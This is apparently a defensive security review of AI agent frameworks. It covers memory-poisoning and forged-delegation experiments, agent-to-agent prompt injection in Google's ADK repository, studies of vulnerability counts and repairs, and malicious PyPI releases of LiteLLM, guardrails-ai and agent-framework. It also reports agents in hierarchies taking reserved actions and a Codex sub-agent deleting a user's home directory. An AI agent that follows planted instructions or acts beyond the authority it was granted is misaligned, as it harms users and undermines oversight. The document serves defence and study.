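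Memory poisoning means getting false information into an agent's memory. It can happen without breaking any access rule, because the agent is allowed to read its own memory.

In the session experiment, Lazer and colleagues inserted false claims into a conversation, for example as a recap or a handoff note. OpenClaw's agent repeated the claims in 66.9% of cases, LangChain's in 78.0%, LangGraph's in 92.6% and AutoGen's in 92.8%. None repeated them in the control without an injection. LangGraph had a verification step and AutoGen had a critic, yet both repeated the claims more often than LangChain, which had neither. A second check by the same model may add little if the model can only check against the same poisoned conversation. OpenClaw's lower rate is a weak reason to choose it, because its accuracy on clean conversations was only 61.3%, compared with 87.5% to 90.7% for the others.

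In the persistent poisoning test, agents in all four frameworks searched a store of records through one shared index, which returned a poisoned record for 82.3% of the relevant questions. The agents then repeated the false claim in 45.1% to 49.3% of cases.

Those persistent-poisoning figures need discounting, partly because 72 of the 156 records in the store were poisoned, a far higher share than most attackers could expect to achieve. Accuracy was also low on clean questions, at 24.1% to 33.3%. The study reports a "false poison rate" of 17.6% to 25.0%, apparently the share of clean answers that the scoring wrongly matched to a false claim. Subtracting that rate from the poisoning figures leaves an effect of roughly 23 to 30 percentage points. The scoring measured similarity of meaning, so it might also have counted answers that mentioned the false claim only to reject it.

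Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *MemoryDojo*, using GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model, with five memory systems. They planted one instruction in a tool result during the first session, then had the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. Four of the systems stored some form of the instruction about 98% of the time, and the fifth, Mem0, did so 61% of the time. Yet the agent pursued the attacker's goal in only 7.8% to 21.0% of later tasks. Much of the difference arose at retrieval. A-MEM returned the planted text in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti, which returns short facts about relationships, did so in 33%.

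Tuning the planted text to each memory system raised the range to between 9.3% and 46.3%. In longer runs that mixed several kinds of work and began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, the range was 0% to 5.3%, probably because the planted text had to compete with more material. Even a low rate per task adds up over a run. With one system, Memora, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs.

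The choice of model matters more when a false memory is stored than after it is retrieved. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026 with documents designed to plant false memories. When the memory concerned an action and the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. Once a false memory had been retrieved for a related task, it influenced the agent's actions in 60% of cases for Claude and up to 89% for the other models. The surrounding software also affected storage, as GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

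Agents that share a memory may be at greater risk. In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, false records corrupted answers more often when they came through another agent or a tool result than when they came from the user.

### Forged delegation and identity

In the delegation experiment, Lazer and colleagues planted a request in a project summary. The request claimed administrative authority and named a protected file. One agent extracted the request into a structured handoff, and a second agent with file access read the file and put the secret in its report. This happened in all four frameworks. The handoff probably made matters worse by making a stranger's text look like an internal work order.

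The protected version checked before the handoff whether the requesting agent had the right to delegate that action. If the agent didn't, the software removed the action and the file path from the message. It also withheld the file tool from the second agent or replaced that agent with one that had no such tool. With these protections, no secret leaked in any framework.

In the identity experiment, an outsider sent a message claiming that a trusted reviewer had approved a request. Every unprotected agent accepted the claim and created a file. In the protected version, a separate reviewer assessed the request and issued a record of the approved action, file name and request identifier. A coordinator checked the record before anything ran. This tied the approval to one specific call, as a sound human approval step does.

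The researchers built part of these protections themselves. In LangChain they wrote checks that ran around the agent, and in LangGraph they fixed the route between steps. AutoGen used a supervising agent, and OpenClaw combined configured permissions with runtime limits. The frameworks provided places to put checks, but someone still had to decide what each check should test. Checking an agent's name or session number isn't enough, because these label the sender without proving its identity.

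Two audits suggest that developers shouldn't expect these checks by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked three frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP, the standard for tool servers, against eight requirements, such as tracing an agent's authority to a person and narrowing it at each handoff. The three frameworks met none of them. MCP's authorisation rules fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met five others. Dantuluri and Sundi chose the requirements themselves and work for a company that sells this kind of protection. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system.

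Mellafe Zuvic (2026) similarly concluded in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that the default code in LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents limits which tools an agent can call, but does not check whether the agent may send a given amount to a given account. Stripe's access keys can limit the types of operation, but not individual payments.

### Which results a stronger model would change

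The choice of gpt-4o-mini probably inflated several of the success rates. Mellafe Zuvic measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call when an injected instruction looked like part of the task. The rate was 100% for gpt-4o-mini, and it averaged 60.3% across the 12 cheaper models and 18.9% across the 15 flagship models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no attempts, but some other flagships had high rates. The averages are rough because they come from one researcher's benchmark, but the gap is large.

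A stronger model might therefore refuse to chain the tools, carry out the decoded instruction or accept the forged approval. The success rates in the memory experiments would probably change too, given the differences Pulipaka and colleagues found. For the other attacks, Lazer and colleagues give one verdict per framework instead of a success rate, so it is unclear how reliably those attacks worked even on gpt-4o-mini.

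The stale file check would fail with any model that carried out the task, because the user had asked for that report and the model couldn't see the link change. The path checks that succeeded don't depend on the model either, nor does the approval step that stopped LangChain's agent. Withholding a tool works equally well however badly the model behaves. AutoGen's protection is harder to classify, because a supervising agent may itself rely on a model's judgement.

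The missing authorisation check is also a flaw in the framework itself. To demonstrate this in LangChain, Mellafe Zuvic replaced the model with a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the framework ran it. Dantuluri and Sundi similarly used a scripted agent in LangGraph. A better model would make such calls less often, but the framework would still run them.

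### Restrictions lost without an attacker

Strong models can lose a restriction even when nobody is attacking. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user wanted preparation done but reserved the final step. In one, for example, the agent was to draft a referral letter but not fax it. Across five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, networks of equal agents in 0.7%, and hierarchies, where supervisors passed work to other agents, in 11.7%. The hierarchies also completed the most tasks (97.1%, compared with about 86% for the other two arrangements).

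Deeper hierarchies did worse, with the rate rising from 2.7% for one level of supervisors to 19.8% for three. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more access to tools, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

Using a strong model to lead cheaper ones was particularly risky. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, the restriction was weakened or missing in 44.7% of runs, but the agents in the hierarchies took a reserved action in only 1.0%. When GPT-5.4 Nano replaced Sol in the worker roles, the rate of reserved actions rose to 24.9%. Sol's restraint as a worker had hidden its failure to pass on the restriction as a leader, so a test of Sol alone would have missed the problem.

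Xu and colleagues compare this with an incident in July 2026, when a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running Sol, to clean up one project folder and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

They also tested two defences. The first checked every call against a policy drawn from the user's original request. The policy was kept outside the team of agents. This defence reduced unauthorised actions in every model configuration and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The second passed a list of permissions from agent to agent, and each agent could narrow the list but not widen it. This eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, because agents couldn't foresee which permissions the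 agents below them would need.

Dantuluri and Sundi recommend narrowing credentials at each handoff. In their simulation, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 actions under this design, and all 8,100 when it inherited the full credentials. But no live model had to decide how much authority to pass on. The agents in *MasDrift* got that decision wrong, which is a warning about this design.

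Checking against the original request has its own weakness, since a model had to turn the request into a policy. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that no such check can be definitive, because intent has no formal definition. They would have the system report a probability and take more care with riskier actions. They also object to counting every blocked workflow as a success. For example, if a check stops an agent from booking a hotel after it has booked the flight, the user is left with a flight and no hotel. They propose that the permission itself include the right to take a compensating action, such as cancelling the flight.

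### The triage agent in Google's ADK repository

Google's public code repository for ADK contained a similar gap between two agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), published by Pillar Security on 3 August, describes a triage agent that read proposed code changes from anyone and could label or comment on them. A more privileged agent acted on instructions in comments, but only if the comments came from a trusted account. The triage agent posted through adk-bot, an account that was trusted because the ADK team had made it a collaborator on the repository.

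An attacker could therefore plant text in a proposed change that led the triage agent to post a comment, and that comment would start the privileged agent with the attacker's instructions. The restriction worked as written, because a trusted account had posted the comment, but it could not determine whose instructions the comment contained.

Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the set-up, not on Google's repository. An attacker who controlled the privileged agent could take its access token, edit other people's comments and post approving reviews as the automation account. That could make a malicious change look reviewed, but a maintainer would still have had to merge it.

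Within days of the discovery, the team added two more agents with the same weakness. One, which also posted as adk-bot, analysed reports from outsiders. The other wrote code fixes when a trusted account asked, and it had access to the bot's long-lived token and a Google Cloud key. Planted text could lead it to run commands that exposed both. Lisichkin could not determine from outside whether the token allowed changes to ADK's main code, so the worst outcome, a compromised release of ADK, remains unproved.

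Lisichkin reported the two problems on 2 and 5 June. The second pair of workflows was gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed that fix on 21 July. Google also hardened the repository against the first problem. It credited Lisichkin publicly but declined to pay a reward for that report, because the attack still relied on deceiving a maintainer. Google said the second problem had less impact because code went through a further internal review before reaching the codebase. It confirmed that the exposed key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI, within a project used only to manage GitHub.

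Google's argument is a good reason to doubt that malicious code would have reached ADK's users, but an outsider could still have started an agent reserved for trusted people. Pillar Security overstates the case by calling it the first real-world exploitation of one agent through another in production, since the full attack ran only in a copy. *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, makes a similar mistake by treating the demonstration as actual harm.

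Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions, so that it doesn't inherit the trust placed in a human collaborator. The privileged workflow could then ignore comments from the triage agent. If maintainers want one agent to start another, the request also needs proof that a person authorised it, in a form the first agent cannot produce by itself.

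## How common these flaws are and how well they are repaired

Nobody knows what share of working agents have flaws like the ones in ADK, LangGraph or Semantic Kernel. Researchers have counted published vulnerabilities, but those counts depend heavily on where people looked and what they chose to report. The counts are better evidence of which mistakes recur and how often repairs fail.

The first count of these flaws came from LLMSmith, a search for vulnerabilities in early software built around language models. Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu report in *Security in the Wild* that it found more than 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks and tools, including 19 that let an attacker run code remotely, and led to 13 CVEs. The software dated from 2023 and has changed a great deal since, so these results are a poor guide to current versions.

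### What three studies counted

*SoK: Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers by far the most vulnerabilities, 529 in 75 projects. The supply chain here includes everything people use to build and run a model, from data storage and training tools to orchestration frameworks and chat interfaces. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues sampled 50 security advisories for 13 open-source projects on GitHub. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) covers 205 records, selected from an initial 2,888 because a language model played some part in the attack. The resulting dataset is called LLMCVE.

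| | Wang and colleagues | Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to October 2024 | Start of each project to June 2025 | Mostly 2024 and 2025 (83.5% of reports) |
| Software | The whole supply chain | Applications, and software that runs models locally | Open-source AI components of any kind |
| Most common problems | Resource control (45.7%), neutralisation of untrusted input (25.1%) | Forged server requests in applications (6), denial of service in local model software (10) | Code injection (31), deserialisation (19), path traversal (17) |
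| Repair | 300 had a fix, and 8% of the fixes were ineffective | 4 had no patch | The best AI agent fixed 54 of the 101 it attempted |

None of the headline figures is a rate for orchestration frameworks. Wang and colleagues place 50.3% of their vulnerabilities in an application layer that includes LangChain, but also caches, gateways to model providers and user interfaces. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues excluded development frameworks. Of their 50 advisories, 29 concerned the software that runs models locally, including 18 for a single project, vLLM. Earlier work had assumed that most risks would cluster in the orchestration code that handles users' input. A project whose maintainers search hard for flaws and publish them will look worse in such a count than one whose maintainers do neither.

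The categories are also broad. In the largest study, resource control covers mistakes in managing memory, files and network connections, many of which are unrelated to safety controls. Neutralisation means making untrusted text harmless before using it, which Semantic Kernel's search filter did not do.

Ma and colleagues tried to isolate the vulnerabilities specific to language models. They counted a vulnerability only if the attack entered through the model, passed through it to another component, or corrupted the model's own behaviour. Just 7% of the records qualified. The model was most often the target of the attack and least often its source.

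That definition is too narrow for judging safety controls. The AWS and LangGraph attacks needed no model turn, so both would probably fall among the 93% that Ma and colleagues set aside. Yet running a tool without the model is one of the clearest ways to bypass the model's refusals.

### Repairs that fail, and how long flaws last

In the largest study, 229 of the 529 vulnerabilities had no available fix. Most of the sample came from a website that pays researchers for finding flaws, so developers may have considered some of the 229 unimportant.

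Wang and colleagues judged 8% of the 300 patches (about 24) ineffective and linked them to 34 recurring vulnerabilities, so some failed patches apparently led to more than one recurrence. Incomplete fixes and inadequate testing were common causes. The true share of ineffective patches may be higher, because a failed patch usually goes unnoticed until someone finds the flaw again.

Further examples from agent frameworks since that study's cutoff include the repeated repairs to ADK's handling of configuration files and to LangGraph's checkpoint loader. In both cases, the first fix blocked the reported attack route but left in place the design that had made it possible.

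Gomez-Rangel and colleagues also estimated how long flaws lasted. The median was 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for software that runs models locally, and the means were longer, at 234 and 504 days. They call this "time to fix", but they measured from the release of the first affected version to the release of the patched one. That is how long users could have been running vulnerable software, including any period when nobody knew about the flaw.

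LangChain's developers fixed its serialisation flaw within weeks of Cyata's report, but the flaw had been in the code for years.

The estimates are also rough. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues timed 46 patched vulnerabilities, but for 19 of them the advisory did not state which version introduced the flaw. In those cases they assumed the flaw had been present since the project's first public release, which can make a recent mistake look years old.

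### How well AI agents repair the flaws

One hope for slow or failed patches is that AI can write better ones. Ma and colleagues could reproduce 101 of their 205 vulnerabilities. For each, they prepared an isolated copy of the software, a description of the problem and a working demonstration of the attack. They asked five coding agents to write patches, running each agent with GPT-4o and with GPT-5.2-Codex. Two of the agents handled only Python and attempted 71 cases. Five researchers read every patch, because a patch can stop the demonstrated attack but leave other routes open.

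The best combination of agent and model, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54 of the 101 vulnerabilities (53%). With GPT-4o, the same agent repaired nine. The 28 cases involving prompt injection were harder, and no combination repaired more than eight of them (29%).

Ma and colleagues conclude that flaws involving a language model are harder to repair than conventional vulnerabilities, for which they give a success rate of 71.8%. The comparison is weak because that figure comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary software bugs. A patch passes the benchmark if it satisfies automated tests, and nobody reads it to look for remaining flaws. Stricter marking of the repairs to language-model flaws could explain much of the gap.

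In 507 of the 626 unsuccessful attempts, the agent produced an incorrect patch. More than 70% of those patches either left part of the flaw unfixed or broke intended functionality.

Ma and colleagues describe one patch that left the flaw in place and another that broke normal use. A LlamaIndex component let a model write database queries and ran them without safeguards. The agent's patch wrapped each query in a standard library function but still ran whatever the model had written. Vanna, a library that draws charts by running code from a model, had a similar flaw. The agent added an allowlist and removed Python's built-in functions, which stopped the attack but also broke ordinary charts. ADK's automated reviewer had recommended a blocklist over an allowlist to avoid the same problem.

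GPT-5.2-Codex is no longer a leading model, and the increase from nine repairs to 54 suggests that current models would do better. But the stronger model improved mainly by making fewer syntax and formatting errors, and incomplete and excessive fixes remained the largest problem. Deciding which generated code a charting library should accept requires knowing what its users need, which a description of the attack doesn't include.

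### Old kinds of flaw in new frameworks

On 5 August 2026, the day of the CoreBreak talk, Yarden Porat and his colleague Shahar Tal gave another Black Hat talk, which Check Point listed as *No Tools Required*. They argued that an attacker can exploit a framework's own logic even when the agent has no dangerous tool.

morphic (2026), in *The Runtime Is the Bug*, summarises The Register's report of the talk. Porat and Tal discussed eleven disclosed vulnerabilities in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, ADK and Microsoft Agent Framework. Most belonged to kinds that security teams have known for decades, such as unsafe deserialisation and path traversal. Others included server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address of the attacker's choice, and use-after-free, a memory error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

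In Microsoft Agent Framework, one user could plant text that put a malicious object into a saved checkpoint. The object ran code on the server when a different user rewound a session. The second user had done nothing unusual, so a filter on that user's messages would have had nothing to detect.

Tal described another case in a podcast from the security company Claroty, *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. CrewAI used an existing library to extract text from PDF files. Tal doubts that CrewAI's developers realised the library would also process images, fonts and compressed data, using a vulnerable parser that he dates to 2005. An agent could therefore trigger the flaw just by reading a document.

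Tal said that nearly every framework examined had a significant flaw and that earlier research on these frameworks was scarce. Most of the repairs were simple, according to Tal, often just adding a missing check or correcting a calculation, though Microsoft reworked how its framework saves and loads state. The simple repairs suggest that such flaws are often easy to fix, but also that no one had looked for them very carefully before.

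He also claimed, too broadly, that a flaw in a framework affects every agent built on it, with no preconditions. The LangGraph attack, for example, worked only in certain configurations, as morphic also points out.

Tal expects AI to help by finding and fixing vulnerabilities quickly, but thinks most important codebases will need one to three years to adopt the practice. None of the projects he and Porat audited had adopted it.

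### Who is responsible for the flaw

Google at first disputed the ADK finding, according to morphic's account of a report in The Register. A component meant for development could write files, including Python code that could run when the program imported it and expose credentials. Google later made changes and paid a bounty of $3,133.70. No public advisory from Google confirms this sequence of events.

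Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, adds that ADK's command for deploying an agent to the cloud also published the vulnerable interface, without a login. This needs confirmation, since Callahan's article is a secondary account. If it is correct, it seriously weakens any defence that the component was only for development, because a developer could expose it by following the normal procedure. Callahan calls Google's eventual fix partial.

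The disagreement extends well beyond Google. Framework developers can reasonably say that a general-purpose library has to run code, load files and accept messages, and that only the application's developer knows which users to trust. Strands Agents' developers take this position on message history, and GitHub's advisory on LangGraph's SQL injection contains a similar argument.

The same reasoning can lead each party to leave security to the next, until nobody is responsible for it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM researchers found this when they attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025. One, a platform for building agents, placed few restrictions on the code it ran because its makers assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. The other was a coding assistant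 that started work when a person tagged a report. Its developers argued that whoever applied the tag was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide instructions in the report that the assistant would read and the person would not, so the consent covered actions the person had no way of knowing about.

Part of the confusion comes from the term prompt injection. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that it is usually a way of delivering an attack and almost never the root cause, and that treating it as the flaw leads developers to fix the wrong things. Thacker earns bounties for such reports and loses money when prompt injection is treated as the flaw, but his view fits the cases here well. In Semantic Kernel, the planted text delivered an argument, and the root cause was that the framework ran it as code. A vendor who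 classifies that report as prompt injection may conclude that nobody can fix it.

Thacker's distinction works less well when no downstream component is faulty, as with the planted hotel review. In that case, the model's inability to separate instructions from data is the closest thing to a root cause.

It would be fair to hold a framework responsible for its defaults and for any promises made in its documentation. Semantic Kernel's filter is an easy case, because developers who used the default settings and made no mistakes were still vulnerable. Strands is a harder case because its documentation plainly states the rule about trusted history, so developers who ignore it share the blame. But a framework can enforce such a rule once, instead of relying on thousands of developers to remember it.

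The classification affects whether a flaw gets a public record. Microsoft issued no CVE for the checkpoint flaw because its framework was not yet generally available. morphic also describes flaws that the researcher Aonan Guan found in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies reportedly paid bounties, but as of April 2026 none of the flaws had a CVE or a public advisory.

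Cloudflare's case shows how this can hurt users. Porat and Tal found that code running on the company's Workers service could read other customers' secrets. According to Tal, Cloudflare confirmed two critical flaws and paid generous bounties, but said the project's policy was not to publish CVEs or advisories. Cloudflare could repair its own servers, but the same software is also available as an npm package. A dependency scanner would not warn developers who had pinned the January version that the June version fixed two critical flaws.

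### What the counts leave out

Sources give different totals even for one research project. Tal told Claroty that he and Porat had reported 21 findings and received 12 CVEs, while accounts of the conference talk give eleven vulnerabilities. The larger total includes the Cloudflare work, and the eleven include flaws that had no CVE, which a count based on CVEs would miss.

Payments also influence which flaws researchers report. Of the 597 unique vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues examined before the final selection, 397 came from huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Ma and colleagues took their list of 230 components from the same platform. Both studies therefore underrepresent software that huntr doesn't cover, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

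New searches keep finding more vulnerabilities. In October 2026, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reported 253 verified vulnerabilities on 118 MCP servers. The count covers tools, so it doesn't directly measure flaws in frameworks, but it shows how quickly a count can rise once someone examines a neglected area. Rising totals for 2024 and 2025 may reflect more software, more scrutiny or worse code, and the studies can't separate these causes.

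The evidence covers little proprietary software. Eykholt and colleagues examined two proprietary products and found weaknesses much like those in open-source frameworks, including poor isolation and command filters that an attacker could bypass. They had expected that stricter reviews might leave such products with fewer or subtler flaws. Two products are too few to estimate a rate, but the results give no reason to assume that proprietary code is safer.

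The number of exposed systems is also unknown. Tal puts LangChain's downloads at about 300 million a month, but an automated test system may download the same package many times a day, and one download may serve a large company. Exposure also depends on configuration, and no public source records how many servers had the combination the LangGraph attack needed.

Reports of exploitation need similar care. The Executive Brief ran the headline *Langflow, LangGraph, LangChain get exploited via basic bugs*. The article combines Check Point's research with work by VulnCheck, a company that monitors attacks. VulnCheck tracked a path-traversal flaw in the file upload of Langflow, a visual tool for building agents. For LangGraph, the public evidence is only a researcher's demonstration. A team deciding what to patch today needs to know whether attackers are already using a flaw, which can't be determined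 from the headline.

Ma and colleagues report that 62% of their vulnerabilities scored 7.0 or higher on the CVSS severity scale, so serious flaws are common among recorded ones. But CVSS has no field for the loss of a safety control. A flaw that lets someone alter a cached file and one that lets an agent skip a manager's approval may both count as harm to integrity. The second can matter far more if the approval was the only check on a payment, though its score will be the same whether or not another check remains.

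Some failures never receive a score because the software is working as its developers intended. OpenAI's input guardrails have limited reach, and LangChain can ignore a rejection when it resumes. Both are documented behaviour, not vulnerabilities as these databases define them. An agent could therefore have no known vulnerabilities and still pay a refund that a person had refused.

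## Malicious releases of agent and guardrail packages

Most of the failures so far began with a developer's mistake or a risky default. An attacker who can publish a new version of a framework or guardrail library doesn't need either, because every computer that runs that version runs the attacker's code. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM (a library that agents use to call models from many providers), the guardrail library guardrails-ai, and Microsoft's Agent Framework.

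### From source code to a running agent

A release normally starts in a source repository, often on GitHub, where other developers can read and review each change. An automated workflow then tests the code and builds it into a package. The workflow runs on a computer called a runner, which on GitHub is usually a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft, a runner may receive source code, cloud credentials, API keys and package publishing tokens. Any program that runs there, including a testing tool or a security scanner, may be able to read these credentials.

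The workflow uploads the package to a registry. On PyPI, a release often consists of a wheel, which is ready to install, and an archive of the source code. But anyone with a valid publishing token can upload files from another computer, and those files don't have to match the repository. Someone who reviews the code on GitHub can therefore miss malicious code that exists only in the package.

An installer such as pip downloads the package and its dependencies. Unless a developer pins a package by naming the exact version to install, pip normally takes the newest version that meets the program's requirements. A server that rebuilds an agent every night can therefore pick up a malicious release without anyone deciding to upgrade. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM attack estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the latest version this way.

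Most packages run their code only when a program imports them, but Python also reads .pth configuration files every time it starts, and these files can run code. Attackers put one in the second malicious LiteLLM release and in both agent-framework releases. The malware then ran whenever Python started in an environment where one of these releases was installed, even for a program unrelated to agents.

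Malicious code runs with the same permissions as the rest of its process, so it can read the process's memory and environment variables, including any API keys there. Python also lets one module replace another module's functions while the program runs. Frameworks, tools and guardrails often share a process, so a malicious package could in principle make a guardrail approve every tool call, supply an approval that nobody gave, or leave entries out of the log. Moving the guardrail to a separate server would protect its code, but the compromised process could stop calling it. Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof is therefore hard to meet for any control that depends on a process that runs third-party packages.

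| | LiteLLM | guardrails-ai | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 0.10.1 | 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |
| First upload (UTC) | 24 March, 10:39 | 12 May, about 01:00 | 17 November, 20:35 |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Exact time not public | About 45 to 55 minutes |
| Attacker's way in | Publishing token exposed through a compromised scanner | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
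| Early detection | A user whose computer crashed | Security researchers | A security company's scan |

### LiteLLM and the compromised scanner

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes how LiteLLM was exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's build workflow did not pin Trivy's version, so it ran the malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read the long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, which it did not need.

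The attackers then uploaded two releases directly to PyPI. In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the code for LiteLLM's gateway server. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added the start-up file, so the malware ran with every Python program in the environment. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also raises the possibility that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI attributes the uploads to an exposed API token, which is consistent with what Dholakia and Jaff describe.

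A bug in the malware helped expose it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company, which sells AI research tools, found the malware after a computer crashed. Nobody there had deliberately installed the new version; a plugin in the code editor Cursor had downloaded it as a dependency of another package. The start-up file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the computer ran out of resources. Without the bug, the release might well have stayed on PyPI for longer.

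FutureSearch found no matching release in LiteLLM's repository and reported the package to PyPI. Hundreds of bots then flooded a public GitHub discussion of the malware, and the repository owner's account closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely compromised the owner as well.

LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. The first report took 1 hour and 19 minutes to arrive, so on LiteLLM's figure the exposure would have ended before anyone had reported the package. The safest period for a team to search is the wider window in LiteLLM's own advice, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the releases.

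Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine, but the number of affected organisations is probably much smaller, as with LangChain's download figures. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies.

The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, among other things, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. Uninstalling LiteLLM was not enough to clean an infected system. The malware also installed a background service disguised as system telemetry, according to OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026). FutureSearch found that on Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many servers, it tried to plant a copy of itself on every server.

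LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and brought in Google's security company Mandiant to investigate. Its staff compared the previous 20 PyPI releases with the source code and found no sign of tampering. On 30 March, LiteLLM published a clean version from a rebuilt workflow with isolated environments.

### guardrails-ai and the May campaign

According to the maintainers' advisory, as reproduced by NVD, the attacker published version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai at about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

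The advisory warns people who installed the release on 11 May. But 6 pm Pacific time that day was 1 am on 12 May in UTC, which many servers use for their logs. A team that searched UTC logs for 11 May alone would have missed the entire period of exposure.

The maintainers' advisory does not explain how the attacker gained the right to publish, though a stolen employee token is a plausible route. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* includes an entry whose title refers to a PyPI account takeover, but the entry's text describes a compromised npm account and a wave of attacks on charting packages on 19 May. The entry is therefore poor evidence about a PyPI release eight days earlier.

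The maintainers saw no requests from the malicious version to their own infrastructure, and found no evidence in their logs that anyone had taken user data through their systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because malware of this kind normally sends stolen data to the attacker's server, and the maintainers would not see that traffic. They advised users to replace every credential the affected machine could reach and to check their GitHub accounts for unauthorised workflows or repositories. The advisory does not describe the payload, but this advice suggests that it stole credentials.

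OSV and NVD published their records on 5 June, more than three weeks after the attack, so a scanner that relied on them would have given no warning until then. OSV's machine-readable data also marks every earlier version as affected, although its text description lists 0.10.0 as unaffected. A scanner using that data could raise false alarms for users who never had the malicious release.

guardrails-ai had already had a weakness in another part of its distribution system. Developers can install individual checks, called validators, from a service called the Guardrails Hub. GitLab records that versions up to 0.6.7 ran a script named in the validator's manifest without properly checking it. Someone able to publish a malicious validator could therefore have run code on the computer of a developer who was trying to add a safeguard.

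On the same night as the guardrails-ai attack, a worm (malware that copies itself to new targets) known as Mini Shai-Hulud was spreading through software packages. OSV's *Malicious code in mistralai (PyPI)* (2026) attributes a malicious release of mistralai, a Python library for using Mistral AI's models, to this worm and to a group called TeamPCP. The worm stole credentials and used them to spread to every package it could reach. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft found that the mistralai release downloaded and ran a second program whenever someone imported the library on Linux. The program's file name imitated Transformers, a popular library from the AI company Hugging Face.

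The guardrails-ai attack was probably part of the same campaign, though the maintainers' advisory doesn't mention that campaign. The timing fits, and OSV's mistralai record may also link the two attacks. The record lists the malicious mistralai version as 2.4.6, but its source data gives 0.10.1, the version number of the malicious guardrails-ai release. Someone may have mixed up two entries from the same investigation.

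Credentials stolen that day led to further attacks. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, attackers stole credentials on 11 May through TanStack, a group of web development libraries, and used them a week later to publish a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension led to a breach of GitHub. The same operator also published malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft library for long-running workflows. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, found that all three durabletask releases appeared within 35 minutes and that none had a matching tag or build in Microsoft's repository.

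The wider series of attacks continued into June. OSV's *Malicious code in pantheon-agents (PyPI)* (2026) describes an agent package that attackers compromised on 8 June with stolen credentials. These records contain no evidence that the worm targeted safety software specifically. It spread wherever it found publishing credentials, including those of people who maintained agent and guardrail packages.

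### Microsoft's agent-framework

The agent-framework package on PyPI is a meta-package, which contains very little code and mainly installs the framework's other parts. SafeDep, a company that scans packages for malware, gives the most detailed timeline of the attack in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026). The first malicious version appeared at 20:35 UTC on 17 November, and SafeDep flagged it 22 minutes later. PyPI had stopped serving it by 21:08, when the attacker uploaded a second version with the same malware under different file names. SafeDep flagged that version after four minutes.

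The second upload is more worrying than the first. Removing the first version protected new users from that file, but the attacker could still publish. A responder who searched only for the first version's file names would also have missed the second.

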